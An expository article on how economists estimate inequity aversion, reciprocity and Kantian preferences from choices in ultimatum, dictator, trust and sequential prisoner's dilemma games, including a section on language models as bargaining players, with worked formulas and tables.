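# Estimating Social Preferences from Choices in Bargaining Games, for Humans and AI Agents

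## Sequential bargaining games and what choices in them can show

Social preferences, also called other-regarding preferences, depend on what others receive, intend or do, and not only on one's own payoff. Experimental economists estimate them from choices in bargaining games, where a player can give up money to change what another player earns. In the first ultimatum game experiment, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published in 1982, one participant had 4 Deutschmarks to divide and offered another 1.20. The second participant could accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing, and chose to reject it. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003), which statistically pools results from 37 papers, describes this case.

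The rejection cost the second participant 1.20 marks and the first 2.80. There are several possible explanations. The second participant may have disliked being behind, since accepting meant earning 1.60 less than the other player, while rejecting left both with zero. They may have wanted to punish an offer that seemed unkind, in which case they might have welcomed the same 1.20 if a throw of dice had produced it. They may also have been following a rule about how anyone in that position should behave, or have simply misread the instructions. *Distribution*, a chapter of an online textbook on behavioural economics, points out that plain altruism does not fit, because rejecting harms both players. One choice cannot show which of the other explanations is right, so researchers collect many choices in games with different payoffs and look for the preferences that would explain most of them.

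### The games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, the pie, and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder accepts, the players receive the proposed shares; otherwise, both get nothing. Suppose the pie is $10, divisible into cents, and each player cares only about money and knows that the other does too. We can solve the game by working backward from the last move. A responder offered x dollars will accept if x is at least a cent and is indifferent if x is zero. The proposer foresees this and, because they keep 10 − x, does best by offering one cent, or nothing if an indifferent responder would accept.

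Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It yields a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is still the best one from any point in the game onwards. This condition rules out threats that a player would not carry out. A responder would gain if the proposer believed a threat to reject any offer under $4, but a responder who cares only about money would accept $1 once it was offered.

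In experiments, people play differently. Across the 75 experimental results that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled, the average offer was 40.4% of the pie and the average rejection rate was 16.2%. Average offers varied considerably between studies, with 26% in one group in Peru and 51% in one in Japan. The share offered fell as the pie grew relative to national income per head, but by less than six percentage points between the smallest and largest pies. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of ultimatum and dictator games, reports that most responders reject offers of 20% or less.

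Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) note in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population* that the money-only prediction assumes both that proposers maximise their own expected money and that they expect responders to accept any positive offer. Generous offers could mean that either assumption is false. A proposer with no interest in fairness will still offer $4 if they fear that a responder would reject $1.

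The dictator game removes that fear. One player, the dictator, divides the sum, and the other has no move. A dictator who cares only about money keeps everything. Many people still give something, though usually less than proposers offer in the ultimatum game. This suggests that ultimatum offers reflect both generosity and fear of rejection.

In alternating-offer bargaining, a responder who rejects an offer becomes the next proposer, but the amount to be divided shrinks with each delay. Suppose there are two stages, with $10 in the first and $4 in the second. The second stage is an ultimatum game in which the second player makes the offer. If both players care only about money, the second player gets practically all of the $4. The first player should therefore offer $4 at the start and keep $6.

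Rubinstein's model of 1982 lets the exchange continue without limit. Write δ₁ and δ₂ for the fraction of its value that the pie keeps for each player after one round of delay, x for the first player's share when proposing, and y for the second player's share when proposing. Each proposer offers the other exactly what waiting would bring, so that 1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x, and hence

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

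With discount factors of δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.5, the theory predicts that the first mover gets 91% of the pie, and with the two values swapped, only 18%. In *Gaming with Fairness*, Zwick and Mak review an experiment by Weg and colleagues that used these values. The agreements did not match the predicted shares and reversed their order, with the first mover getting the least where the theory predicts the most. Equal division of the money described the agreements better than the theory did.

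Bargainers do not always move towards equality. When Rapoport and colleagues replaced the shrinking pie with a fixed cost per round, players with the lower cost generally obtained the extreme shares predicted for players who care only about money, once they had some experience. Weg and Zwick then added an option to quit, which left both players with nothing except their accumulated costs. A player who cares only about money would never quit, and participants did so in just 4 of 108 games. Yet by the third time they played, the upper quartile of opening demands by low-cost first movers was $14 of a $20 pie, compared with $18 when nobody could quit. People can thus look fair-minded under one set of rules and self-interested under another, so an estimate from one game may not apply to the next.

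In the trust game, an investor decides how much money to send to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies the amount, often by three, and the trustee decides how much to return. *Distribution* describes a simple version in which an investor with $10 either keeps it or invests it. If the investor invests, the trustee receives $30 and either keeps it all or splits it equally. A trustee who cares only about their own money keeps the $30. An investor who foresees this keeps the $10, although each could have had $15.

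The sequential prisoner's dilemma has the same tension but gives each player only two options. The first mover cooperates or defects, and the second mover sees that choice before making the same decision. The second mover always earns more by defecting, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. If both care only about money, the second mover always defects, and the first mover expects this and defects too. In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020), 96 students in Zürich played this game. As first movers, 56% cooperated. As second movers, 47% cooperated after the first mover cooperated, and 16% did so after the first mover defected.

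### From choices to preferences

Economists cannot observe preferences directly, so they infer them from choices, an idea called revealed preference. A shopper who could afford either of two baskets and takes the first reveals that she likes it at least as well as the second. The observer has to know which options were available, and the choices have to be consistent. If the shopper took basket A when she could afford B, she should not take B at other prices where A costs less than B.

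A responder's choice fits this scheme because the result of each option is known. If the offer is $2 out of $10, accepting gives the responder $2 and the proposer $8, and rejecting gives both nothing. The proposer chooses without knowing the result, which depends on the responder's answer. *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, by Castillo, Cross and Freer, therefore treats an offer as the choice of a lottery that pays the proposed division with the probability that the responder accepts, and otherwise pays nothing. An observer can see the offer but not the probability, because it is the proposer's belief.

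| Game | Choice with known payoffs | Choice that rests on a belief about the other player |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | Responder's answer | Proposer's offer |
| Dictator | Dictator's division | None |
| Alternating offers (finite) | Answer to the last offer | All offers and all earlier answers |
| Trust | Trustee's return | Investor's transfer |
| Sequential prisoner's dilemma | Second mover's reply | First mover's choice |

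Castillo and colleagues show that consistency tests still work despite this difficulty, under fairly weak assumptions. They assume that players welcome any change that raises everybody's payoff, provided that nobody gains more than they do, and that proposers expect responders to have such preferences. A proposer's offers should then pass the shopper's test. Of 83 participants who bargained over pies of various sizes, 69 passed it as proposers without a violation, and 54 passed the corresponding test as responders. Passing shows that some preferences and beliefs of this kind could explain the choices, but measuring how much a player dislikes inequality requires further assumptions.

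An estimate of that sort has three parts. The first is a utility function, which assigns a value to every outcome. The most widely used, the Fehr-Schmidt model, starts with the player's own money and subtracts an amount for each unit by which the player is behind or ahead of the other player. The second is the player's beliefs, meaning the probabilities they assign to the other player's possible moves. The analyst also needs a choice rule, a formula that turns utilities into choice probabilities, because people do not always pick the option with the highest value.

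Bellemare and colleagues combine the three as follows. Let vⱼ be the proposer's utility from the division in offer j, and Qⱼ the proposer's own probability that the responder accepts it. Rejection has a utility of zero, so the offer is worth Qⱼvⱼ in expectation. The proposer picks the offer with the highest Qⱼvⱼ + λεⱼ, where εⱼ is a random error and λ, the noise parameter, governs how far choices depart from utility maximisation. With errors whose differences follow a logistic distribution, this gives the logit rule:

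P(offer j) = exp(Qⱼvⱼ/λ) / Σₖ exp(Qₖvₖ/λ).

A responder has no need of Q, and accepts with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−vⱼ/λ)), where v is now the responder's own utility.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a proposer who cares only about money can offer $2 or $5 out of $10, and believes that responders accept $2 with probability 0.4 and always accept $5. The low offer then has an expected value of 0.4 × $8 = $3.20, and the equal split is worth $5. The proposer chooses the equal split 86% of the time at noise level λ = 1, but only 59% of the time at λ = 5. If the proposer instead believes that responders accept $2 with probability 0.9, the low offer is worth $7.20, and the proposer chooses the equal split only 10% of the time at λ = 1. The utility function is the same in both cases, so researchers can't separate beliefs from preferences using offers alone.

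Random behaviour can also look like concern for fairness. In two-stage bargaining, the first offer should equal the amount that would remain after a rejection, so offers should rise with that amount. Goeree and Holt, in *Asymmetric Inequality Aversion and Noisy Behavior in Alternating-Offer Bargaining Games*, point out that concern for fairness and random behaviour weaken this relation in the same way. An analyst who doesn't account for noise will therefore mistake some of it for a social preference.

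### The strategy method

A responder who receives only one offer reveals only one choice, and proposers seldom make the offers that would be most informative. Experimenters can instead use the strategy method, in which a player states a response to every possible move before learning the actual one. Bellemare and colleagues asked responders from a Dutch internet panel whether they would accept each of eight divisions of 10 euros, and the answer to their proposer's actual offer determined the payment. Some experimenters ask only for the lowest acceptable offer, which is quicker but doesn't let responders report that they would also refuse an offer that is too generous.

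The strategy method can yield much more data than direct play. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, cite a game that 66 pairs played, in which only five first movers passed the decision to the second mover. Direct play would have yielded five second-mover choices instead of 66.

People may respond differently to an imagined offer than to a real one. Brandts and Charness found 29 comparisons of the two methods, of which 16 showed no difference, four showed one and nine were mixed. The strategy method is less reliable for measuring punishment. In an experiment by Brosig and colleagues, 42% of second movers punished a selfish move at a low cost to themselves when it had actually happened, but none did under the strategy method. In Oxoby and McLeish's ultimatum game, about half of responders accepted 3 out of 10 under the strategy method, but little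 more than a tenth did when responding to an actual offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues, comparing across studies, instead found that responders were less willing to accept under the strategy method, so the direction of any bias in ultimatum games is unsettled.

Chen and Schonger (2025), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, give a theoretical explanation for the problem. The two methods are equivalent when only money counts, but participants act on their utilities, which can include more than money, such as anger at an offer they have just received. This matters for estimation because rejections of low offers provide most of the information about the envy parameter (α), the utility lost per unit by which the other player is ahead. If the strategy method makes responders less angry, the estimate of α will be too low for live bargaining.

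### Language models as players

Researchers now run the same games with language models, which receive the rules as text and return a move. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) told models in one version of the ultimatum game that they had $10 to distribute between themselves and a person, explained what would happen if the person accepted or refused, and asked how much they proposed and why. They asked each model each version of the question 50 times, using a fresh instance every time so that no answer could depend on an earlier one. Using fresh instances also lets a researcher present every possible offer to the same model as if each were the real offer, which human experiments cannot do.

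In other respects the data are harder to interpret. The model earns no real money, and Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded human studies without real payment from their meta-analysis. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) reports that the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, significantly affects how models divide money in the dictator game. A utility function fitted to such choices therefore describes a model under particular instructions. It summarises behaviour, as it does for people, whether or not the model feels anything about the outcome.

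These choices matter in practice when people delegate bargaining to AI agents. An agent that turns down low offers can lose its owner a profitable deal, and one that gives away most of the pie costs its owner money whenever it proposes. Araujo and Uhlig tested six models, all but one small enough to run on a consumer notebook. The models' average offers ranged from 7.5% of the pie (GPT-5 mini) to 67.9% (Llama 3.2).

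Owners may not want the hardest bargainer either. In the first of two experiments in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged every split that favoured the dictator less appropriate when a language model chose it on someone's behalf than when a human did. When two agents bargain, the outcome depends on both agents' social preferences and on what each expects of the other. If both insist on the larger share, their owners will get nothing. An agent known to accept anything can expect to be offered one cent, as in the money-only solution.

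## Utility functions for inequity aversion, reciprocity and moral rules

Economists have proposed several utility functions for players in bargaining games. In all of them, players value their own money. Depending on the function, players also care about the gap between payoffs, the total payoff, the intention behind the other player's move, or what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

### Inequity aversion

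Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed a function with two parameters. A player i who earns xᵢ while the other player j earns xⱼ has the utility

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

The envy parameter α is the utility a player loses for each dollar they are behind, and the guilt parameter β is the utility they lose for each dollar they are ahead. Suppose α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Getting $4 while the other player gets $6 is worth 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3. Getting $6 while the other player gets $4 is worth 6 − 0.25 × 2 = 5.5, and an equal split of $5 each is worth 5. This player dislikes being ahead but still prefers it to equality, because the extra dollar outweighs the 0.5 lost to guilt.

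Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least zero, less than 1 and no larger than α. They consider β = 1 implausible because a player with that value would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead by a dollar. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will pay $1 to reduce the other player's earnings by (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $1.25 at α = 4, and some people do punish at such prices. Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people enjoy being ahead (a negative β), but leave them out because they would hardly change the predictions for the games they study.

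The function also rests on the assumption that equality is the standard of fairness. That is reasonable in a laboratory, where participants arrive as equals and receive their roles at random. In other settings, people may compare themselves with someone other than their bargaining partner, or feel that one side has earned a larger share.

The model implies a smallest share that a responder will accept. Let the pie be 1 and the offer s, with s below one half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s, and accepting is worth

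s − α(1 − 2s).

Rejecting is worth zero, so the responder accepts if s(1 + 2α) ≥ α, that is, if

s ≥ α / (1 + 2α).

| Envy parameter α | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.44 |

As α increases, the threshold rises quickly at first and then flattens, never reaching one half. Raising α from 0 to 0.5 adds 25 percentage points, whereas raising it from 1 to 4 adds only 11, so small differences between high thresholds correspond to large differences in α. In the 1982 experiment, the participant who refused 1.20 out of 4 marks, a share of 0.30, must have an α of at least 0.75 if this model is right.

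The guilt parameter plays no part in the threshold. An offer above one half is worth s − β(2s − 1) to the responder, which is positive for every β below 1, so the responder always accepts. To learn about β, researchers need choices by someone who is ahead, such as a dictator. A dictator who gives away a share s of up to one half has the utility

(1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)s.

Each dollar given costs the dictator a dollar but narrows the gap by two. If β exceeds 0.5, utility rises with s up to an equal split, so the dictator gives half. If β is below 0.5, utility falls with s, so the dictator gives nothing. At β = 0.5, the dictator is indifferent between all gifts up to half. Giving more than half always lowers utility, because it costs money and leaves the dictator with less than the recipient.

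An ultimatum proposer with β above 0.5 also offers half. A proposer with a lower β wants to keep as much as possible, and if they know the responder's α, they offer the smallest share the responder will accept. If they don't know α, a higher offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves them less, so the best offer depends on how they think α varies among responders.

Inequity aversion can also have no effect on behaviour. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a market in which several proposers make offers to a single responder, who can accept only the highest. A proposer who loses earns less than the responder, so each has reason to outbid the others, since the winner earns money and ends up ahead of the other proposers. In equilibrium, at least two proposers offer the whole pie, whatever their α and β. Roth and colleagues ran this game in four countries with nine proposers per responder, and play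 reached the predicted outcome after five or six rounds.

With one proposer and several responders, a responder who refuses a low offer can't prevent inequality if somebody else accepts it. There is always an equilibrium in which responders accept any offer. If all n players are equally inequity averse, the highest offer that responders can hold out for is

α / [(1 − β)(n − 1) + 2α + β].

At α = 1 and β = 0.5, this comes to a third of the pie with a single responder and a seventh with nine. In the one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, 71% of responders would accept an offer of zero by the fifth and last round. The same preferences can therefore produce equal splits in bargaining and very unequal ones in markets. This supports the model, but it also means that choices in such markets reveal little about α or β.

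### Squared gaps and relative shares

The dictator prediction is wrong for many people. In an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, which Fehr and Schmidt report, about 20% of dictators gave nothing, about 20% gave half, and the other 60% gave something in between. A model in which utility falls linearly with inequality can't explain the gifts in between, because if the first dollar is worth giving, so is every further dollar up to equality.

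Bellemare and colleagues allow the cost to bend by adding squared terms. Write g for the gap between the two payoffs. The utility is then

xᵢ − α₁g − α₂g² for a player who is behind, and

xᵢ − β₁g − β₂g² for a player who is ahead.

Setting α₂ and β₂ to zero gives the Fehr-Schmidt model again. Now take a dictator with $10 who keeps 5 + g/2 and so is ahead by g. Utility is highest where another dollar of gap brings as much money as it costs in guilt, at

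g = (0.5 − β₁) / (2β₂).

With β₁ = 0.1 and β₂ = 0.04, the best gap is $5, so the dictator keeps $7.50 and gives $2.50.

When a player has less than the other, a negative α₂ means that each further dollar of disadvantage lowers utility by less than the one before. Bellemare and colleagues found this pattern in their Dutch sample. The smallest acceptable share then depends on the size of the pie. With α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = −0.01, a responder demands at least $2.36 out of $10, or 24%, and at least $4.36 out of $20, or 22%. Under the linear model with α = 0.5, the smallest acceptable share is 25% for any pie.

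Bolton and Ockenfels, in a theory they published in 2000, assume that people care about their own money and their own share of the total, and like that share to be close to equal. Castillo and colleagues give a simple function of this type. A responder who receives x while the proposer receives y has the utility

x − |x/(x + y) − ½|.

If the responder gets 1 and the proposer 2, the responder's utility is 1 − 1/6 = 5/6, so the responder accepts. If the amounts are 0.1 and 0.2, the responder's share is still one third, but the utility is 0.1 − 1/6, which is negative, so the responder rejects. For a given share, the money grows with the pie but the discomfort of a low share does not, so people should accept smaller shares of larger pies. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offered slightly smaller shares of larger pies, which is consistent with this, although proposers could have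 had other reasons.

When two players divide a single pie, a player's share determines the gap between their payoffs, so the Bolton-Ockenfels and Fehr-Schmidt models are hard to tell apart. The models differ more sharply when there is a third player, because Bolton and Ockenfels assume that people compare themselves only with the group average, whereas Fehr and Schmidt assume that they compare themselves with each of the others separately.

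Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, tested Bolton and Ockenfels's model against Fehr and Schmidt's. A participant could take 600 units of experimental money while the other two players earned unequal amounts that averaged 600, or take 575 so that all three earned the same. Either way, the participant earned the average of the other two payoffs, so someone who cared only about their own money and relative share would take the 600. But 54% chose the 575. That contradicts Bolton and Ockenfels's model but fits Fehr and Schmidt's, as well as a wish to help whoever earns least.

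### Efficiency and concern for the worse off

Charness and Rabin doubted that people dislike inequality as such. Rejecting a low ultimatum offer both punishes the proposer and makes payoffs equal, so anger and a taste for equality lead to the same choice.

Their own function gives the other player's payoff a weight that depends on who is ahead. For players A and B, with payoffs π_A and π_B, B's utility is

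U_B = wπ_A + (1 − w)π_B,

where w is ρ if B is ahead and σ if B is behind. If A has misbehaved, w falls by a further amount θ. As *Distribution* shows, the model without θ is the Fehr-Schmidt formula in different notation, with β = ρ and α = −σ. What separates the theories is which values they allow.

| Motive | Weights | When B is behind A | When B is ahead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | σ ≤ ρ ≤ 0 | wants A to have less, or doesn't care | wants A to have less, or doesn't care |
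| Inequity averse | σ < 0 < ρ < 1 | wants A to have less | wants A to have more |
| Social welfare | 0 < σ ≤ ρ ≤ 1 | wants A to have more | wants A to have more, at least as strongly |

People with social-welfare preferences value efficiency, meaning a larger total, but care most about whoever has least. Charness and Rabin write this motive separately as

V = (1 − m)πᵢ + m[δ × (lowest payoff) + (1 − δ) × (sum of payoffs)].

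Here m measures how much the player cares about the common good, and δ how much of that concern goes to the worst-off person. Setting δ = 1 leaves only concern for the lowest payoff, and δ = 0 only concern for the total. For two players, this reduces to the earlier formula with

ρ = m / [1 + m(1 − δ)] and σ = m(1 − δ) / [1 + m(1 − δ)].

With m = δ = 0.5, for example, the weights are ρ = 0.4 and σ = 0.2. A larger m raises both weights, while a larger δ widens the difference between them.

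A responder with σ above zero never rejects a positive offer, so rejections have to come from θ. If the proposer has misbehaved, the responder's weight while behind is σ − θ, and the acceptance threshold becomes

(θ − σ) / [1 + 2(θ − σ)]

whenever θ is larger than σ. A responder with σ = 0.1 and θ = 0.6 refuses less than 25% from a proposer who has misbehaved, exactly like a Fehr-Schmidt responder with α = 0.5. If a lottery had set the same terms, this responder would accept anything. Rejections of deliberate offers alone therefore cannot tell envy from anger.

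Breitmoser and Tan (2017), in *Why Should Majority Voting Be Unfair?*, propose a variant called reference-dependent altruism. A player's utility is xᵢ + axⱼ, where the weight a rises once the player's own payoff reaches a reference point. The reference point can be the other player's payoff or what the player expected to earn beforehand. Utility jumps at that point, so a player may reject a poor proposal and gamble on a better one in the next round. A single-round ultimatum game has no next round, so the player accepts any positive offer if both values of a are zero or more.

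### Kindness and second-order beliefs

In most of these models, a division of money has the same value however it came about. Reciprocity theories drop this assumption. Rabin's (1993) model was the first of a series in which people reward kind intentions and punish unkind ones. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) call the role of intentions the most controversial question in modelling fairness.

Rabin starts from an equitable payoff, a standard for what one player ought to leave the other. An act is kind if the actor means to give the other player more than this, and unkind if the actor means to give less. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, who in 2004 extended the idea to games with successive moves, set the standard halfway between the most and the least that the actor could have given, leaving aside wasteful options. Hence

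kindness = what the actor expects to give − ½(most possible + least possible).

Suppose a proposer can offer a responder either an equal split of $10 or a split that gives the proposer $8 and the responder $2. The proposer offers the second. How kind this offer was depends on what the proposer thought the responder would end up with, and therefore on whether the proposer expected the responder to accept.

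Let p be the probability, in the proposer's mind, that the responder accepts the $2, and suppose the proposer is certain that the responder would accept the equal split. The proposer then expects the unequal offer to give the responder 2p dollars and the equal split to give 5. The halfway point is (5 + 2p)/2, and the kindness of the unequal offer is

2p − (5 + 2p)/2 = p − 2.5.

This is negative for every possible p. It is −1.5 if the proposer was sure of acceptance and −2.5 if the proposer was sure of rejection, because a proposer sure of rejection knowingly left the responder with nothing.

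The responder can't observe p and has to form a belief about it, which we can call q. Since p is what the proposer believes about the responder, q is a belief about a belief, or second-order belief. The responder's utility is their own money plus a term that multiplies three things: a reciprocity parameter Y, the perceived kindness q − 2.5, and how much the responder gives the proposer in return, measured against the equitable payoff. Accepting instead of rejecting brings the responder $2 and the proposer $8. It therefore changes the responder's utility by

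2 + 8Y(q − 2.5).

The responder rejects when this is negative, which happens when Y exceeds 1/(10 − 4q). This threshold is 0.17 for a responder who thinks the proposer expected acceptance (q = 1) and 0.10 for one who thinks the proposer expected rejection (q = 0). A responder with Y = 0.13 therefore accepts in the first case and rejects in the second, even though only the second-order belief q differs.

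Accepting and rejecting can each be self-sustaining, because each is the responder's best choice when everyone expects it. An analyst who sees only the responder's answer would therefore need to know q to work out Y. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, by contrast, the answer depends only on α and the payoffs.

Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out of their model partly because beliefs about beliefs make a theory much harder to apply. They also object that Rabin's model of intentions, which covers only two players who move simultaneously, makes wrong predictions for sequential games. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, it allows an equilibrium in which the second mover cooperates even after a defection, but none in which the second mover cooperates only in return for cooperation. Experiments mostly show the opposite pattern. The models of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger and of Falk and Fischbacher avoid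 this problem.

Falk and Fischbacher (2006) instead measure unkindness by taking the inequality of the offer and scaling it by an intention factor, which depends on comparing the offer with each alternative in turn. As Charness and Rabin describe the model, people resent a refusal to share equally more than a refusal to come out behind. Suppose a proposer dividing $10 can offer only $2 or $8, and offers $2. Offering $8 would have left the proposer behind, so the $2 offer is easier to forgive than it would be if an equal split had been available.

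### The same offer with different alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether responders' decisions to reject an offer depend on what else the proposer could have offered. They used mini-ultimatum games, in which the proposer has only a few possible offers, so an experimenter can keep one offer fixed and change the others. Responders rejected identical offers at systematically different rates depending on the alternatives.

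The $8–$2 offer shows what the theories predict in such a design. The kindness values in the table use Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's halfway standard and assume that the proposer expected the responder to accept any offer.

| What else the proposer could offer (proposer, responder) | Kindness of the $8–$2 offer | Fehr-Schmidt prediction |
|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | −1.5 | reject if α > 0.33 |
| $2, $8 | −3 | reject if α > 0.33 |
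| Nothing else | 0 | reject if α > 0.33 |
| $10, $0 | +1 | reject if α > 0.33 |

The last column is constant because the responder always chooses between the same two results. It would also be constant under the Bolton-Ockenfels model, squared payoff gaps, altruism, and the Charness-Rabin model without θ. Falk and colleagues' finding contradicts all of these models as complete accounts of rejection. Reciprocity theories predict that rejection rates differ, but they don't all rank the rates in the same order. Under the halfway standard, the offer is least kind when the proposer could have given away $8, whereas in Falk and Fischbacher's theory it is less kind when the alternative was an equal split than when it was giving away $8.

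Fehr and Schmidt foresaw part of this difficulty. They discuss an experiment by Blount in which responders received offers from either a proposer or a random device. Some responders rejected unequal offers in both cases, which no theory based purely on intentions can explain, but the smallest acceptable offer was significantly higher when a proposer chose it. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α may partly reflect anger at bad intentions, but should still be constant across games in which people make the offers. The mini-ultimatum result undermines this defence, because people chose the offers there too and a single α still can't account for the different rejection rates.

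### A Kantian weight

Alger and Weibull, in a theory of 2013, describe a person who partly follows the rule of acting as one would want everyone to act. They call this person *homo moralis*. The Kantian weight κ runs from 0, for plain self-interest, to 1, for someone who asks only how well they would do if the other player used the same strategy. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, use a utility function that combines this weight with envy and guilt:

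U = (1 − κ) × (own expected payoff, given one's beliefs about the other player)

+ κ × (own expected payoff if the other player used one's own strategy)

− α × (expected amount behind) − β × (expected amount ahead).

Each player is equally likely to move first or second, so a strategy has to say what one would do in either role.

In one sequential prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 75 if both cooperate, but if only the first mover cooperates, the first mover earns 10 and the second earns 90. Leaving out envy and guilt for now, we can consider a player who will cooperate as first mover but hasn't decided whether to return cooperation as second mover. This player would earn 75 in either role if both players returned cooperation, and an average of 50 (10 as first mover and 90 as second) if neither did. The Kantian term is therefore 25 points higher for returning cooperation.

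Self-interest favours defection, which brings 15 points more if the person moves second and the first mover cooperates. The person moves second with a probability of one half. If they believe the first mover will cooperate with a probability of one half as well, the expected gain from defection is 3.75 points. Returning cooperation is better if 25κ > 3.75(1 − κ), that is, if κ is above 0.13.

If the reward for mutual cooperation falls from 75 to 45, no value of κ makes this person return cooperation. A world in which everyone exploits cooperation still yields an average of 50, so the Kantian term now favours defection as well. A Kantian returns cooperation only when universal cooperation yields more than universal exploitation. Defecting would put an inequity-averse second mover 80 points ahead, so they cooperate if β exceeds 15/80 = 0.19 in the first game and 45/80 = 0.56 in the second.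 Someone with β = 0.6 therefore returns cooperation in both games.

The Kantian term does little to explain choices in ultimatum games. In the games Lu and colleagues use, the two shares of an unequal split, such as 80 and 20, average to the equal share of 50. Someone equally likely to be on either side therefore earns the same on average whether everyone offers and accepts the unequal split or everyone offers the equal one. Lu and colleagues write that a Kantian proposer offers the unequal split, but with these payoffs only the self-interested part of the function makes the proposer prefer it. The Kantian term doesn't favour rejecting a low offer either, so a model still needs α or some form of reciprocity to explain rejections.

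### Choices that tell the models apart

Choices are most informative when two motives that usually favor the same option favor different ones. Charness and Rabin designed 29 games to create such choices and collected 1,697 decisions from 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. In the first three rows below, nobody moves before the chooser, who therefore has no kindness to repay or insult to punish.

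| Choice | Inequity aversion | Social welfare | Reciprocity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 each, or 400 for oneself and 750 for the other | 400 each | 400 and 750 | either |
| 400 each, or 375 for oneself and 750 for the other | 400 each | 375 and 750 if σ > 0.07 | 400 each |
| 200 for oneself and 800 for the other, or nothing for both | nothing for both if α > 0.33 | 200 and 800 | 200 and 800 |
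| Same unequal offer, from a person or from a lottery | same answer | same answer | more rejections of a person's offer |
| Same unequal offer, with different alternatives | same answer | same answer | answer can change |

Envy is most likely to show in the first choice, where participants can hold the other player down to 400 at no cost to themselves. One third did so, the highest rate of such behaviour that Charness and Rabin observed. In the second, about half paid 25 to give 350 more to someone who would then be far ahead of them. A participant motivated by envy, self-interest or a taste for equal shares would have made the opposite choice. In the third, none of 36 participants chose to leave both players with nothing, even though responders often reject the same division in ultimatum games.

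The third result suggests that rejections come from anger rather than envy, but Charness and Rabin warn that the evidence is limited because few participants destroyed the money even when the other player had treated them badly. Charness and Rabin used the strategy method, which can weaken punishment, and had each participant play both roles.

EconPort, an online teaching resource, describes a more direct comparison in its *Mini-Ultimatum Game Experiment*, which adds two dictator games as controls. If a person rejects an unequal division as a responder but accepts it as a dictator choosing between the same payoffs, this suggests reciprocity. If they refuse it in both roles, inequity aversion is the more likely explanation.

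Other games in the Charness-Rabin data show that reciprocity is asymmetric: participants helped less often after being harmed, but no more often after being treated well. They sacrificed to help the other player in 44% of cases when that player had not had a move, 36% when that player had treated them well, and 11% when that player had harmed them. A model with θ, which lowers the weight on a player who has misbehaved and never raises it, fits this pattern better than a kindness formula that treats reward and punishment symmetrically.

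One game showed the opposite pattern. The first player could either take 750 and leave the second player nothing, or let the second player choose between the first two results in the table: 400 each, or 750 for the first player and 400 for the second. When given the choice, only 6% of second players chose 400 each, compared with about 30% when the first player had no move or had made a hostile one. Gratitude seems to have removed much of the envy, at least when generosity cost the second player nothing.

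Charness and Rabin could not draw equally sharp conclusions about the motives of first movers, whose beliefs they had not measured.

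## Fitting a utility function to accept-or-reject and giving choices

Responders and dictators know what each of their options will pay, so an analyst can estimate how they value payoffs without knowing their beliefs, unless the model includes reciprocity that depends on second-order beliefs.

### Bounds from single choices

In the Fehr-Schmidt model, accepting s points out of 100 is worth s − α(100 − 2s) to a responder who is behind. If the responder accepts, this must be at least zero, so

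α ≤ s / (100 − 2s).

A rejection means α is at least this large. For example, someone who accepts 10 points out of 100 has an α of at most 10/80 = 0.125, and someone who rejects 20 but accepts 30 has an α between 0.33 and 0.75.

| Offer out of 100 | α of a responder who is indifferent |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 2 |
| 45 | 4.5 |
| 49 | 24.5 |

The bounds become very wide near an equal split. A responder who rejects 30 and accepts 40 could have any α from 0.75 to 2, and one who rejects 45 could have any α above 4.5. To calculate an average, researchers have to assign a specific α to responders with no upper bound. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), which pools Fehr-Schmidt estimates from 40 articles, mentions a widely used pair of games that cannot produce an α above 4.5. There may also be no lower bound. A responder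 who accepts 10 points could have an α of 0.1, an α of zero, meaning no envy, or a negative α, meaning that the responder likes the other player to be ahead.

A dictator's gift provides even less information about β, since in the linear model it shows only whether β is above or below 0.5. Researchers can narrow the range by offering other pairs of payoffs. Suppose a participant can either take 100 and leave the other player nothing, or give both players x. The first option is worth 100 − 100β and the second is worth x, so the participant is indifferent when β = 1 − x/100. Someone who prefers 70 each to the unequal option, but not 60 each, has a β between 0.3 and 0.4. More than half of the tasks used to estimate β in Nunnari and Pozzi's collection are short lists of payoff pairs like this.

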